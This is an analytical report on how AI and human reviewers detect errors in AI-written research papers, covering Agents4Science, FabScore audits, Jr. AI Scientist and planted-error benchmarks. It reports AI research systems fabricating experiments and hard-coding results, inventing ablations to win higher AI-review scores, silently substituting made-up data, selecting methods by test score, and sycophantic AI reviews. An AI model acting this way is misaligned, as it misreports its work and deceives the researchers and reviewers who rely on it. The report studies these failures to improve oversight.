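Human reviewers can also miss text errors like these. The reviews of Sakana AI's successful workshop paper didn't mention a similar mismatch between the text and a plot. An AI reviewer would plausibly have noticed it. But Bianchi and colleagues only give examples of contradictions that the AI reviewers caught. They don't count the ones the reviewers missed, so the examples don't show how reliable the reviewers were.

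The AI reviewers could also recognise a narrow study. One objected that a paper, apparently about public transport, covered only two overlapping lines at off-peak times and used simplified models of demand. The human expert made nearly the same objection. This is a fairly easy point to raise, because authors often state such limits themselves.

In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) describe the reviews of three papers written by their AI system, which starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. The AI reviewers generally found the work technically sound and clear. They also praised its thorough ablation studies, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. They objected that the gains over the original methods were small, the ideas were not very new, the papers lacked comparisons with rival methods,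 and the theory was thin. The conference rejected all three papers, and Miyai and colleagues think the objections were fair.

They then checked newer papers from the same system against its code and results. Some of these papers described extra experiments the system had never run, often in the ablation and analysis sections. Miyai and colleagues say the conference's reviews mostly apply to the newer papers too, but they don't say whether the rejected papers also contained invented experiments. If they did, the AI reviewers had praised one of the parts most likely to be made up. Their four objections are about how much the papers contributed, and would still hold if the system had run every experiment it reported.

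At least one apparent catch was probably a false alarm. Gemini gave a paper the lowest score, 1, partly or wholly because the paper cited a model called "GPT-5-2025-08-07", which the review treated as fictional. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and it was one of the conference's other two AI reviewers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came out earlier, so its training data presumably didn't mention GPT-5. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* repeats the claim that the model doesn't exist and lists the review among the AI reviewers' successes. After a 1 from Gemini, the paper would have needed 11 of the 12 points available from the other two reviewers to reach a human expert.

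### Where the human experts disagreed

Gemini called one paper about making machine-written text more human "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", and described its evaluation as rigorous. The human expert noticed that the paper did not show a complete analysis of its three datasets, and wrote that either the experiments were unfinished or the paper reported only the favourable results. The paper also gave little detail about the literature study behind its principles of human writing.

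Gemini could have seen this without the code, because the results were missing from the manuscript. The expert found the gap by comparing the reported results with what the paper's design called for. Bianchi and colleagues describe Gemini's praise as sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter. That fits Gemini's high average, but a flattering review can also hide a failure to check anything. A reviewer would need the run logs to decide between the expert's two explanations.

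The unofficial analysis describes a similar disagreement, in which a human expert gave a paper a 2 because its benchmark was flawed, while the AI reviewers liked it. The size of the gap is doubtful because this is the paper with the impossible AI average of 6.0. According to the analysis, human reviewers also tended to notice leaked test data and unfair comparisons that AI reviewers overlooked, though nobody has established which side was right. The analysis gives no counts for this pattern.

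Other experts had no complaint about the technical work. An economics professor wrote that the results of a paper simulating job markets with AI agents were "well supported", and the paper later won one of the conference's three top awards. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, an organiser quotes a Nobel laureate in economics calling one AI-led paper "technically very well done". Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, said in Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important", and that technical skill can "mask poor scientific judgment".

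Wechsler criticised the papers' importance, which people can probably still judge better than AI can. Her view that the papers were correct is harder to assess without their code. The organisers expected reviewers to miss errors, and the conference's public table, *Paper Submissions*, has a column for later code audits.

Each paper also had only one human reader. If experts agree about as often as conference reviewers usually do, a second expert would have reversed many of the first one's preferences, so a difference between an AI score and a single human score is weak evidence that the AI reviewer was wrong. The case of the incomplete datasets is stronger evidence because the expert named a specific fault that others can check.

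### References that don't exist

The organisers also ran a program that checked every reference in every submission by extracting its title and other details and searching the web for a match. The program flagged references it couldn't match, and a notice listing some of them appeared with the paper on OpenReview, the site that hosts the reviews. About 44% of the submissions (111 papers) had no flagged references, and the other 142 had at least one.

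The 56% of papers that were flagged did not necessarily contain invented references. Bianchi and colleagues don't report that anyone verified the flags by hand, and ICLR's similar search wrongly flagged many real works. Even a small error rate can flag many papers when each has a long reference list. Suppose that every paper has 30 references, all of them real, and that the program fails to find 2.7% of real works. It would then flag about 1 − 0.973^30, or 56%, of the papers, the same share as at the conference.

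Some authors reported invented references themselves. One wrote in the disclosure form that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related". The true share of papers with invented references could still be far below 56%, but measuring it would require checking a sample by hand.

The check can also miss bad citations, because a match shows only that a source exists, not that it supports the claim. Miyai and colleagues found no invented references in the newer papers they examined, but did find real ones cited where they were irrelevant. Their system had read only the abstracts of many of the works it cited. Min Min Fong, an economist whose team used AI to study towing fees in San Francisco, told Science News that the AI kept giving the wrong date for a change in the city's rules. She discovered the error by going to the original source.

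Invented references also get past human reviewers at the main conferences. Goldman (2026) reported in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the company GPTZero had found them in at least 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1.1% of those it scanned. Three or more reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero sells the tool it used, but says that a member of its staff verified every flagged citation. NeurIPS's board replied that it had told reviewers to look for such references, and that a wrong reference doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's content. ACL, a leading conference on language technology, found citations to works that don't exist in over 100 papers already accepted for 2026. After human experts confirmed the flags, ACL withdrew the acceptances, and later decided that the authors must go through the normal resubmission process.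 Reviewers had caught many other cases earlier, but ACL doesn't say how many, so the share they caught is unknown.

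## Agents4Science: what code audits found that reviews had not

The public reviews from Agents4Science show what the reviewers objected to, but finding what they overlooked requires examining the code. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE* (2026), audited 54 of the conference's papers with an automated tool, FabScore, and then checked whether the AI reviews had raised the same problems. FabScore found 1,027 claims that the code, data or saved results contradicted. The AI reviews had questioned 142 of them, or 13.8%.

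Chen and colleagues call these claims fabrications, a term they use for any reported result that conflicts with the artifacts. It covers errors caused by a bug in a formula as well as invented numbers, so it doesn't necessarily imply dishonesty.

### How FabScore works

FabScore is a series of prompts for a coding agent, meaning a language model that can read files and run commands. For the main study, Chen and colleagues used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent receives a paper and its code, and works through four steps:

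1. *Claim extraction.* The agent lists every figure and every numerical result in the tables and the results section. Each number in a table is a separate claim. The agent skips captions, settings such as the batch size, and statements without numbers, so it never checks a sentence like "our method performs far better".
2. *Static analysis.* The agent reads the code, logs and saved results without running anything. This settles some claims, for example when a log records a different number from the one in the paper.
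3. *Execution.* For claims that are still open, the agent runs the relevant experiment and compares the output with the paper. If a results file is missing, it must first try to recreate the file with the authors' own scripts.
4. *Verdict.* The agent gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | When the agent gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code, saved results or a new run support the claim |
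| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from those in the paper |
| Experiment fabrication | The code runs a different experiment from the one in the paper |
| Result fabrication | The experiment matches the paper, but its output differs from the reported number |
| No code files | Nothing in the code relates to the claim |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code or output exists, but not enough to decide |

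When a claim has more than one kind of fabrication, the agent records only the one from the earliest stage, in the order data, experiment, result. Missing code alone never counts as fabrication. The agent has to find concrete evidence that contradicts the paper.

FabScore tests whether a number comes from the experiment described in the paper, not whether the experiment was sound, so a verified claim can still be worthless. If authors openly describe an unfair comparison and their code carries it out, all their numbers pass. Sakana AI's workshop paper would probably have failed, because its text described a penalty on hidden states but its code penalised embeddings. The overlap between its training and test data would be harder to catch. Rerunning the code would produce the same kind of overlap and a similar score, so the agent would have to notice that the paper describes the test expressions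 as unseen.

### How far to trust its detections

Chen and colleagues asked six people with AI research experience to check FabScore's detections in 30 randomly chosen papers, ten of them from Agents4Science. Two of the six judged each detection separately and then agreed on a verdict. The group confirmed 142 of the 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%, and agreed with FabScore's label for the type of fabrication in 119 of those 142. In the other 23, they thought the right label was experiment fabrication, so FabScore may undercount that type.

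This is a good result, but it is less reassuring for the conference papers than it looks. FabScore found an average of 19 fabrications per paper across the 54 conference papers. Ten papers at that average would have had about 190, more than all 30 papers in the check had together. The experts therefore saw few of the heavily fabricated papers that account for most of the 1,027 claims. They also saw FabScore's explanation as they judged, which makes it easier to agree.

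The experts looked only at claims that FabScore had flagged, so Chen and colleagues don't know its recall, the share of all fabrications it finds. But they also ran the same 30 papers through a second coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, and the results suggest an upper limit. Codex flagged 337 claims, and the experts confirmed 270 of them. If the papers contain at least 270 fabrications, Claude Code's 142 are at most 53% of the total. This assumes that both agents divided the papers into claims in the same way, which may not be exactly true.

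Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised far fewer false alarms. That is the right priority when a false alarm could lead to a wrongful accusation of fabrication. But this choice means the study probably undercounts the errors in these papers, and nobody knows how many of the uncounted errors the reviewers caught.

### Accepted and rejected papers

The 54 papers consist of all 27 accepted papers with available code and a sample of 27 rejected ones.

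| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 27 | 27 |
| Papers with at least one fabrication | 16 (59.3%) | 22 (81.5%) |
| Claims | 2,438 | 1,387 |
| Verified claims | 19.8% | 30.0% |
| Unverifiable claims | 68.5% | 16.5% |
| Fabricated claims | 11.7% | 53.6% |

Papers with fabrications may have been less likely to be accepted, as Chen and colleagues suggest from the difference between 59.3% and 81.5%, but 54 papers are too few to show it. A chi-squared test, which compares the counts with those expected if fabrication and acceptance were unrelated, gives a statistic of about 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.07, or about 0.14 with the usual correction for small samples. The 95% confidence interval for the 22-point gap runs from roughly −1 to 46 percentage points, so the reviews may have filtered out a lot of fabrication or none.

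In accepted papers, 11.7% of claims were fabricated, compared with 53.6% in rejected ones. Much of this gap comes from unverifiable claims. FabScore left more than two thirds of the claims in accepted papers unresolved, either because the code was incomplete or because the agent could not handle the experiments, for instance when they took too long to run. Among the claims it could resolve, 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. A handful of papers could account for the remaining difference, because one bad script can produce dozens of fabricated claims.

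FabScore verified only about one in five numbers in the accepted papers, so the 11 papers with no detected fabrication are not necessarily sound. Some may have had too little code for the agent to contradict anything.

Chen and colleagues also report that over 70% of conference submissions contained fabrications, but that is the rate in their sample. Half of the sample was accepted papers, whereas the conference accepted only 19% of the papers it reviewed. Reweighting the sample to match that acceptance rate gives about 77%, assuming papers without code contained fabrications as often as the rest.

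They find the figure surprising because people had helped with these papers, while two fully automated systems in the study, the original AI Scientist and MLR-Agent, had fabrications in 43% and 50% of their papers. But the conference papers averaged 71 claims each, compared with 42 and 18 for the two systems. A paper with more claims has more chances to contain at least one fabrication, so the paper-level rates don't show that human help increased fabrication.

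### What the AI reviews had raised

For each of the 1,027 fabricated claims, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether the paper's three AI reviews had raised concerns about it, to compare the audit with the reviews. This gives a coverage rate, the share of errors found by an audit that the reviews also raised.

| Type of fabrication | Found by FabScore | Also raised in an AI review | Coverage |
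|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 27 | 14 | 51.9% |
| Experiment | 883 | 90 | 10.2% |
| Result | 117 | 38 | 32.5% |
| All | 1,027 | 142 | 13.8% |

(That the reviews raised 142 claims and the experts confirmed 142 detections is a coincidence.)

Experiment fabrications make up 86% of the total, so they largely determine the overall rate. For the other two types together, coverage is 36%.

The pattern probably arises because the three types leave different traces in the manuscript. Authors usually describe their data several times, in the abstract, the setup and the tables. If the code uses different data from the paper, some of these descriptions may contradict each other or the sizes may not add up. A reviewer can sometimes spot the problem by looking up a dataset's name. Across all 144 papers that Chen and colleagues audited, which include the output of three automated systems, 21% of data fabrications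 involved a dataset name that was wrong or didn't exist.

In 86% of result fabrications, the number in the paper differed from the one in the saved results. One paper by the FARS system, for example, reports a change of about 10 percentage points where the results file has 2.2. A careful reader can notice such an error if the AI system copied the number correctly elsewhere in the paper, but not if it made the same mistake everywhere.

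Experiment fabrications often leave no trace in the paper. The most common kind, at 45%, is a simulated or typed-in value where the code should have measured something. The system can produce a value that suits the paper's argument. Another 24% are formulas or measures that were implemented incorrectly. In these cases, the manuscript may print the correct formula while the table may report a believable number computed with a different one.

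The problems the AI reviewers cited fit this explanation. Chen and colleagues found 49 reviews that questioned at least one fabricated claim, and used Claude to sort them by the problem mentioned. Of these, 31 (63.3%) cited a contradiction within the paper, and only two (4.1%) cited a mismatch between the paper and its code. The other 16 cited mathematically implausible values or a lack of quantitative evidence.

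The exact percentages deserve less weight than the explanation. There were only 27 data fabrications, possibly from a few papers, so the 51.9% could easily have been 30% or 70% with a different sample. The low figure for experiment fabrications is based on many more claims, but these are also clustered within papers.

### Two submissions with typed-in results

Chen and colleagues describe two conference submissions in more detail, and both had invented scores in the code.

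Submission 307, which the conference rejected, proposed a method for detecting anomalies in networks that change over time. In a section on real datasets, it reported that the method's F1 score, a common measure of detection accuracy, was 15–30% better than that of existing methods. The code contains no such comparison on any real dataset. It has a typed-in list of F1 scores (0.85, 0.72, 0.68 and 0.65) labelled as the paper's own method, and the comment "For demonstration, creating synthetic data".

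A reviewer with only the manuscript would have had little reason to doubt this claim, since an improvement of 15–30% is believable and the section's heading refers to real data. The reviewer could have asked for more detail about the datasets, but only the code shows that nobody ran the experiment. Submission 307 was one of the papers in the human check. The experts' two disagreements about whether a detection was a fabrication at all both concerned result fabrications, so they must have accepted that this claim was fabricated.

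Submission 220 is about an AI and a human who learn to adapt to each other. In its main test, two simulated players, one standing in for the human, cooperate to reach a goal on a small grid within 80 steps. The paper defines the success rate as the share of attempts that reach the goal, and reports 85.5 ± 4.5% for its method. According to Chen and colleagues, the evaluation script sets a base rate of 0.85 and adds random noise from a bell curve instead of counting successful attempts.

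The noise makes the results look more real. *Co-Alignment*, a September 2025 preprint by Li and Song, reports the same table entry for the same method. It compares the method with a simpler baseline that scored 70.3 ± 5.7% and gives the difference as 2.97 standard deviations. A reviewer who recalculated this from the printed means and standard deviations would get 2.96, and rounding can explain the discrepancy. Statistics calculated correctly from made-up data are consistent with each other, so checking the table's arithmetic would not have exposed the problem.

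But the rest of the preprint contradicts the table. Li and Song also tested 15 variants of the method, changing one setting or component at a time. The best reached the goal in 18.8% of attempts and the worst in none. Their baseline, which lacks three of the method's components, reportedly reached it in 70.3%. Both results can be right only if each of those single changes hurts the method far more than removing three components at once.

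The appendix reports 500 attempts for each variant, in five runs of 100. A success rate out of 500 has to be a multiple of 0.2%, but the appendix lists rates such as 6.25%, 9.38% and 15.63%, which match 2, 3 and 5 successes out of 32. The variants were therefore probably tested on 32 attempts each, and their poor scores look more like real measurements than the 85.5% does.

None of the six experts checked FabScore's verdict on submission 220, so this contradiction is useful independent support for it. If the submitted version had the same results for the variants, a reviewer could have had strong grounds for suspicion without the code. The reviewer would still have needed the code to learn that the 85.5% was simulated and not, say, a result from an easier version of the task.

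### Why 13.8% is hard to interpret

The rate is calculated per claim, and FabScore found an average of 27 fabricated claims per affected paper. A reviewer who doubts one of those 27 gives the organisers a reason to check the whole paper, but is counted as catching only one claim.

The detection rate is higher when counted by paper. Each paper had three AI reviews, so the 49 reviews that questioned a fabricated claim must have covered at least 17 of the 38 papers with fabrications, or 45%. The true figure could be much higher if those reviews were spread over more papers. For an organiser deciding which papers to audit, this per-paper figure is more useful than the 13.8%.

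On the other hand, a reviewer who asks for more evidence about a result may get credit even if they never suspected that nobody had run the experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 decided whether each review counted as a match, and Chen and colleagues don't report any human check of its decisions, so it is unclear whether the matching was strict or lenient.

About 72% of the fabricated claims came from rejected papers, so the 13.8% figure mostly reflects what AI reviewers wrote about those papers. Chen and colleagues give no separate rate for accepted papers, which would better show how fabrications get through review. That rate could well be lower, since a paper would have been less likely to be accepted if its reviewers had found serious contradictions.

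The comparison also leaves out every paper without available code, including 21 of the 48 accepted ones. Authors who don't share code may have more problems to hide, or they may work in fields where papers don't involve code.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the code. The conference's reviewers were models from 2025 that had to judge a whole paper, including its originality and importance. The auditor was a newer model with a single task, a GPU and permission to run experiments. Part of the difference must come from access to the code, since even a skilled reviewer can't see a score typed into a file they don't have. But a newer model might also have noticed more contradictions from the manuscript alone, such as the one in submission 220.

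There is no coverage rate for the human experts. One of them reviewed each of the 16 accepted papers with fabrications, but some may have raised a fabricated claim and still recommended acceptance, or recommended rejection and been overruled by the organisers. Comparing the human reviews, which are public, with FabScore's findings would show whether either happened.

### The organisers' own audits

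The organisers also audited the submitted code, and the public Agents4Science table of papers links to the available reports. Claude Code wrote these reports too, but it gave each paper an overall risk level and a list of concerns instead of a verdict on each claim.

In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) for submission 284, Claude Code wrongly flagged the model names "gpt-5", "gpt-4.1", "o3" and "o4-mini" as non-existent and rated the problem critical. OpenAI had released all four by the date of the audit, 14 October 2025. The report refers to the models available "as of January 2025", so the agent was apparently relying on out-of-date knowledge, as Gemini had in its review of another paper. Access to the code doesn't help with an error about the outside world, but a quick web search would have corrected this one.

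FabScore could also make this mistake. Its instructions treat a model that never existed as an experiment fabrication, and about 45 of the 1,174 experiment fabrications across all 144 papers involved an unavailable model or dataset. The experts' check found no false alarms of this kind, but any auditor that doesn't look up newly released models will keep running into the problem.

Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) for submission 157 is wrongly dated October 2024, a year before the conference. The auditing agent found that the code did what the authors said, but still reported "medium-high concern", partly because the study had only one participant. That criticism is reasonable, but a reviewer could have made it from the manuscript. In Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) for submission 197, the agent found working code but missing experimental data, and rated the paper "medium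 risk".

These labels combine judgements about whether the code matches the paper, whether the results are there to check, and whether the study was well designed. So an organiser can't treat "medium-high concern" as evidence of fabrication, or compare papers by their labels alone. The reports are more useful as lists of things to check. The audit of submission 284 also came too late to influence the conference's decisions, which had been announced nine days earlier.

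### The developers' audit of Jr. AI Scientist

The developers of an AI system can check its papers more thoroughly than an outsider can, since they have every log and know what the system was supposed to do. Miyai and colleagues, who developed Jr. AI Scientist, checked three of its papers that were newer than the three Agents4Science had rejected. They had already selected each paper from six candidates after looking at the results and the code.

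All three papers still had problems. The method section of one describes a processing step that was optional in the code and that the system never switched on. Two papers include findings that the figures don't support. Two of the papers describe invented experiments, although the developers had told the system not to report results it didn't have. Miyai and colleagues warn that even human reviewers might miss these experiments because they are not in the main results.

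Some of the invented results came from the way Jr. AI Scientist revises its papers. Before finishing a paper, it asks an AI reviewer for feedback and revises the text. When the reviewer asked for more thorough ablation studies, the system often made some up, and the reviewer gave the paper a higher score. Telling the system not to invent results was not enough to stop this. Giving it well-organised summaries of the experiments it had run helped more, but did not solve the problem.

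Higher scores did not always mean more accurate papers. Miyai and colleagues scored all 18 candidate papers with DeepReviewer, an AI model trained to review papers. For one of the three topics, they chose a paper with a score of 6 over others with 6.25 and 6.5, because the higher-scoring papers contained more false numbers and claims. This is only one topic, and the differences in score are small.

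Miyai and colleagues conclude that current AI reviewers cannot detect when a paper's text doesn't match its actual results. FabScore's comparison suggests that this is slightly too strong, since AI reviewers questioned 38 of the 117 Agents4Science claims that conflicted with the results. But the reviewers relied on contradictions within the manuscript, and an invented ablation study creates none if it agrees with the rest of the paper.

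During development, the team also found errors that FabScore might miss. One of the system's tasks was to tell images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The standard test code processes the two groups separately, so every batch contains only one kind of image. Jr. AI Scientist repeatedly wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using the other images in its batch. Those images all had the same correct answer, so the adjustment leaked information about it and could raise the measured accuracy without improving the method. None of the three selected papers used such a method. If a paper did, its description could match the code exactly and its reported accuracy could be reproducible, so a reviewer would need to know how the test code builds its batches to find the error.

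## Tests with planted errors: how much any reviewer finds

An audit can reveal only the missed errors that the auditor finds. Researchers who plant errors in a paper can count how many of them each reviewer misses. Medical journals ran such tests on human reviewers long before AI systems wrote papers. Their results are a necessary baseline, because a missed error in an AI-generated paper can be attributed to AI authorship only if reviewers would have caught it in a paper written by people.

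### Human reviewers at medical journals

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998, *Who reviews the reviewers?*) wrote a manuscript about an invented trial of a migraine drug, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors. More than two thirds of them failed to notice that the results did not support the conclusions, although they could have seen this from the manuscript alone.

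In *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper the *BMJ* had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a day of face-to-face teaching, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them all the same three papers over several months. Between 418 and 522 reviewers took part for each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

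| Trial | Planted errors | Reviewers | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, 13 minor | 203 | About 34% of the major errors |
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 221 | 2 (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, 5 minor in each of three papers | 418–522 per paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors (29–33%) |

The *BMJ* reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. They were worse at catching errors about the study's context. Training had only a small effect. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

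In two of the trials, reviewers who were more favourable to the paper had found fewer of its errors. Among the *BMJ* reviewers, over 60% of those who recommended rejection had spotted the biased randomisation, compared with under 40% of the rest. In Baxt and colleagues' trial, reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, and those who recommended acceptance found 17%. Part of the difference may arise because a reviewer who has decided to reject a paper has a reason to list more faults. Either way, a favourable review is weak evidence that the reviewer looked hard and found nothing.

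Several reviewers find more errors than one, but they still miss many. If each finds 29% of the errors independently, three will find about 64% (1 − 0.71³). This is an upper limit, because some errors are easier to find than others and all three reviewers will tend to find the same ones.

These trials are old, they come from medicine, and the *BMJ* reviewers knew they were taking part in a study. Still, the results are similar enough to suggest that reviewers normally miss most of the serious errors in a paper. The misses at Sakana AI's workshop and at Agents4Science therefore don't prove that errors are harder to find in AI-generated papers. Showing that would require planting the same errors in papers by people and papers by AI systems, then comparing how many the reviewers catch in each.

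### AI reviewers on known errors

AI reviewers did badly on the 2025 tests. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 91 errors in 83 published papers. The errors were real rather than planted, and serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them.

*FLAWS* (2025) used a language model to insert errors that invalidated a key claim in peer-reviewed papers, producing 713 paper-error pairs. GPT-5 did best, identifying 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses for each.

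A model may detect an error and still leave it out of its review. *ProReviewer* (2026), which presents an AI reviewer of that name, counts an error as found only if the review lists it among the paper's weaknesses. On 115 papers with one planted error each, ProReviewer found the error in 27% of cases and the reviewer from The AI Scientist-v2 in 21%. ProReviewer had recorded some of the remaining errors in its working log and then dropped them.

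The leading models of 2026 have found a much larger share of planted errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and GPT-5.5 found 71. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints. The errors covered citations, numbers, mathematics and general faults, each at three levels of severity.

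| Test | Errors | Best system | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT | 91 natural | o3 (2025) | 21% |
| *FLAWS* | 713 planted | GPT-5 (2025) | 39% |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 planted | ProReviewer, built on Qwen3-8B (2025) | 27% |
| Litvak | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 (2026) | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 177 planted | Skepthical, which combines several models (2026) | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 180 planted | GPT-5.5 (2026) | 81% |

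Better models probably account for some of this rise, but nobody can say how much, because whoever designs a test also decides how hard it is. Litvak's first batch of errors was so easy that the models found practically all of them, so he made the next ones harder, partly by deleting information from the papers. His 71% therefore partly reflects how hard the errors were when he stopped. The errors in the set built by Zubeldia and colleagues range from typos to abstracts that contradict the paper. These figures don't show that AI reviewers are twice as good as the *BMJ*'s, because the tests differ in difficulty and no human reviewers read the papers in either of the two tests.

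Comparisons within a test are more informative. When asked in one sentence to write a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. With a detailed prompt of 978 lines, Gemini found 37.3%. Zubeldia and colleagues also found that detailed instructions raised the coding agent Claude Code from 28.8% to 61.0%, with the same model and tools. It wrote scripts to check the numbers when given the long prompt, but only read the paper and replied when given the short one. Knowing that an AI reviewed a paper is therefore of little use without knowing which model it was and what instructions it had.

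Citation errors were the hardest to find. On the astrophysics papers, Skepthical found 47% of them, and no other system found more than 27%. Skepthical is required to fetch and read the cited works. Claude Code could have fetched them too, but never did. On machine-learning papers, the better models did about as well as Skepthical, probably because their training data included the literature. Zubeldia and colleagues developed Skepthical themselves, but they stopped changing it before they collected the papers, and they report the cases where other systems did better.

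A reviewer that objects to every sentence would find every planted error, so these detection rates need a false-alarm rate beside them. Published false-alarm rates differ enormously. In SPOT, only 6.1% of the errors that o3 reported were on the benchmark's list of known errors, but some of the others may be real errors that nobody had found before. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of models and some automatic checks to judge reviewers' objections to unaltered papers. By that measure, less than 10% of most systems' objections were false. The true rates are probably a little higher, because the panel considered only clear-cut objections and didn't count ambiguous ones as false. Objections to the mathematics were false much more often, 30% of the time on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers.

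Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but his data show how many comments someone would have to check. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments to find its 71 errors, or about seven per error. Pooling all the systems raised the total to 93 errors, while running the same model three times added nothing, so the gain came from using different systems. The eleven systems in his results table together made 3,641 comments, or 364 per paper. Many must be duplicates, and some of the others must be right about faults that were in the papers before the errors were planted, but nobody has sorted them.

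### Four faults in systems that do research

These tests all used papers by people. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* instead examined two open-source systems that do research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. Its researchers looked for four faults:

- *poor choice of benchmarks*, such as testing a method only on easy datasets;
- *data leakage*, where information from the test data gets into training;
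- *misuse of metrics*, such as reporting only the measure that looks best;
- *post-hoc selection*, where the system tries several methods on the test data and reports the winner.

The researchers gave both systems an invented problem, so that neither could have seen it in training. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might require an even number of squares and a red shape in fourth place. Because they wrote the rules and made the data, the researchers could create conditions where each fault would be visible.

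*Benchmarks.* The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets for testing their method. The datasets had random names and came in random order, with their difficulty hidden, but each came with the best score so far, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory made a choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and in 82.4% of those it took the first four on the list. The AI Scientist-v2 leaned towards easy datasets when it could see the earlier scores, drawing 47.1% of its picks from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. In both cases, the resulting paper names four respectable-looking datasets, and a reader can't tell how the system chose them.

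To check for leakage, the researchers flipped the labels on 20% or 30% of the test items. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a score well above that would mean something had gone wrong. Neither system peeked at the test data, but the check revealed a different and arguably worse fault. The AI Scientist-v2 scored between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs because it had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up. Agent Laboratory also did this in two of 20 runs, and did not disclose this in either paper.

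*Metrics.* The task came with two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with many different shapes:

shape-weighted accuracy = Σ *cᵢ* × (1 if item *i* is correct, otherwise 0) ÷ Σ *cᵢ*

where *cᵢ* is the number of different shapes in item *i*. The other does the same with colours. By mislabelling 30% of the test items with the most shapes, or the most colours, the researchers could make either measure look worse, and then see whether the system reported only the flattering one. There was little sign of this. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions: when they listed the shape measure first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, even when that made its results look worse. With the colour measure first, it usually reported both, though in three of ten runs it reported only the shape measure when that was the flattering choice. Three runs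 are too few to read much into. The AI Scientist-v2 usually reported both, but in about 40% of its runs it used neither and substituted measures of its own.

*Post-hoc selection.* Both systems run several candidate experiments, and an internal scoring step picks the one to pursue or report. The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects and reassigned their test scores in reverse order, so the candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result. They changed nothing else. If the scoring step did not use test results, its choices should have stayed the same.

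| How often the system chose | Original scores | Swapped scores |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidate in training, Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Worst candidate in training, Agent Laboratory | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| Best candidate in training, The AI Scientist-v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst candidate in training, The AI Scientist-v2 | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The clearest of the four results is that The AI Scientist-v2 chose the worst candidate about half the time when that candidate had the best test score. How much choosing by test score inflates a paper's results depends mainly on the size of the test set. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 200 test items, each measured score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the highest of the five scores will be about 3.3 points too high on average if their errors are independent. On 10,000 items, it will be less than half a point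 too high. Readers can't correct for this inflation if the paper presents only one method.

These results cover two systems on one artificial task. The AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with o3-mini because its usual model was no longer available. Newer systems may do better.

### The paper alone, or the paper with logs and code

The same researchers then tested how well a judge could detect the four faults. For each fault, they collected 200 projects, half of which had it. The judge was a May 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt describing the fault. It judged the projects from the paper alone, and also from the paper, logs and code.

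| Fault | Found, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Found, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of metrics | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Post-hoc selection | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Here the false-alarm rate is the share of sound projects in which the judge reported the fault. With only the paper, the judge reported the fault in sound projects almost as often as in faulty ones, and its overall accuracy was 51%, about chance. With the logs and code, its accuracy was 74%.

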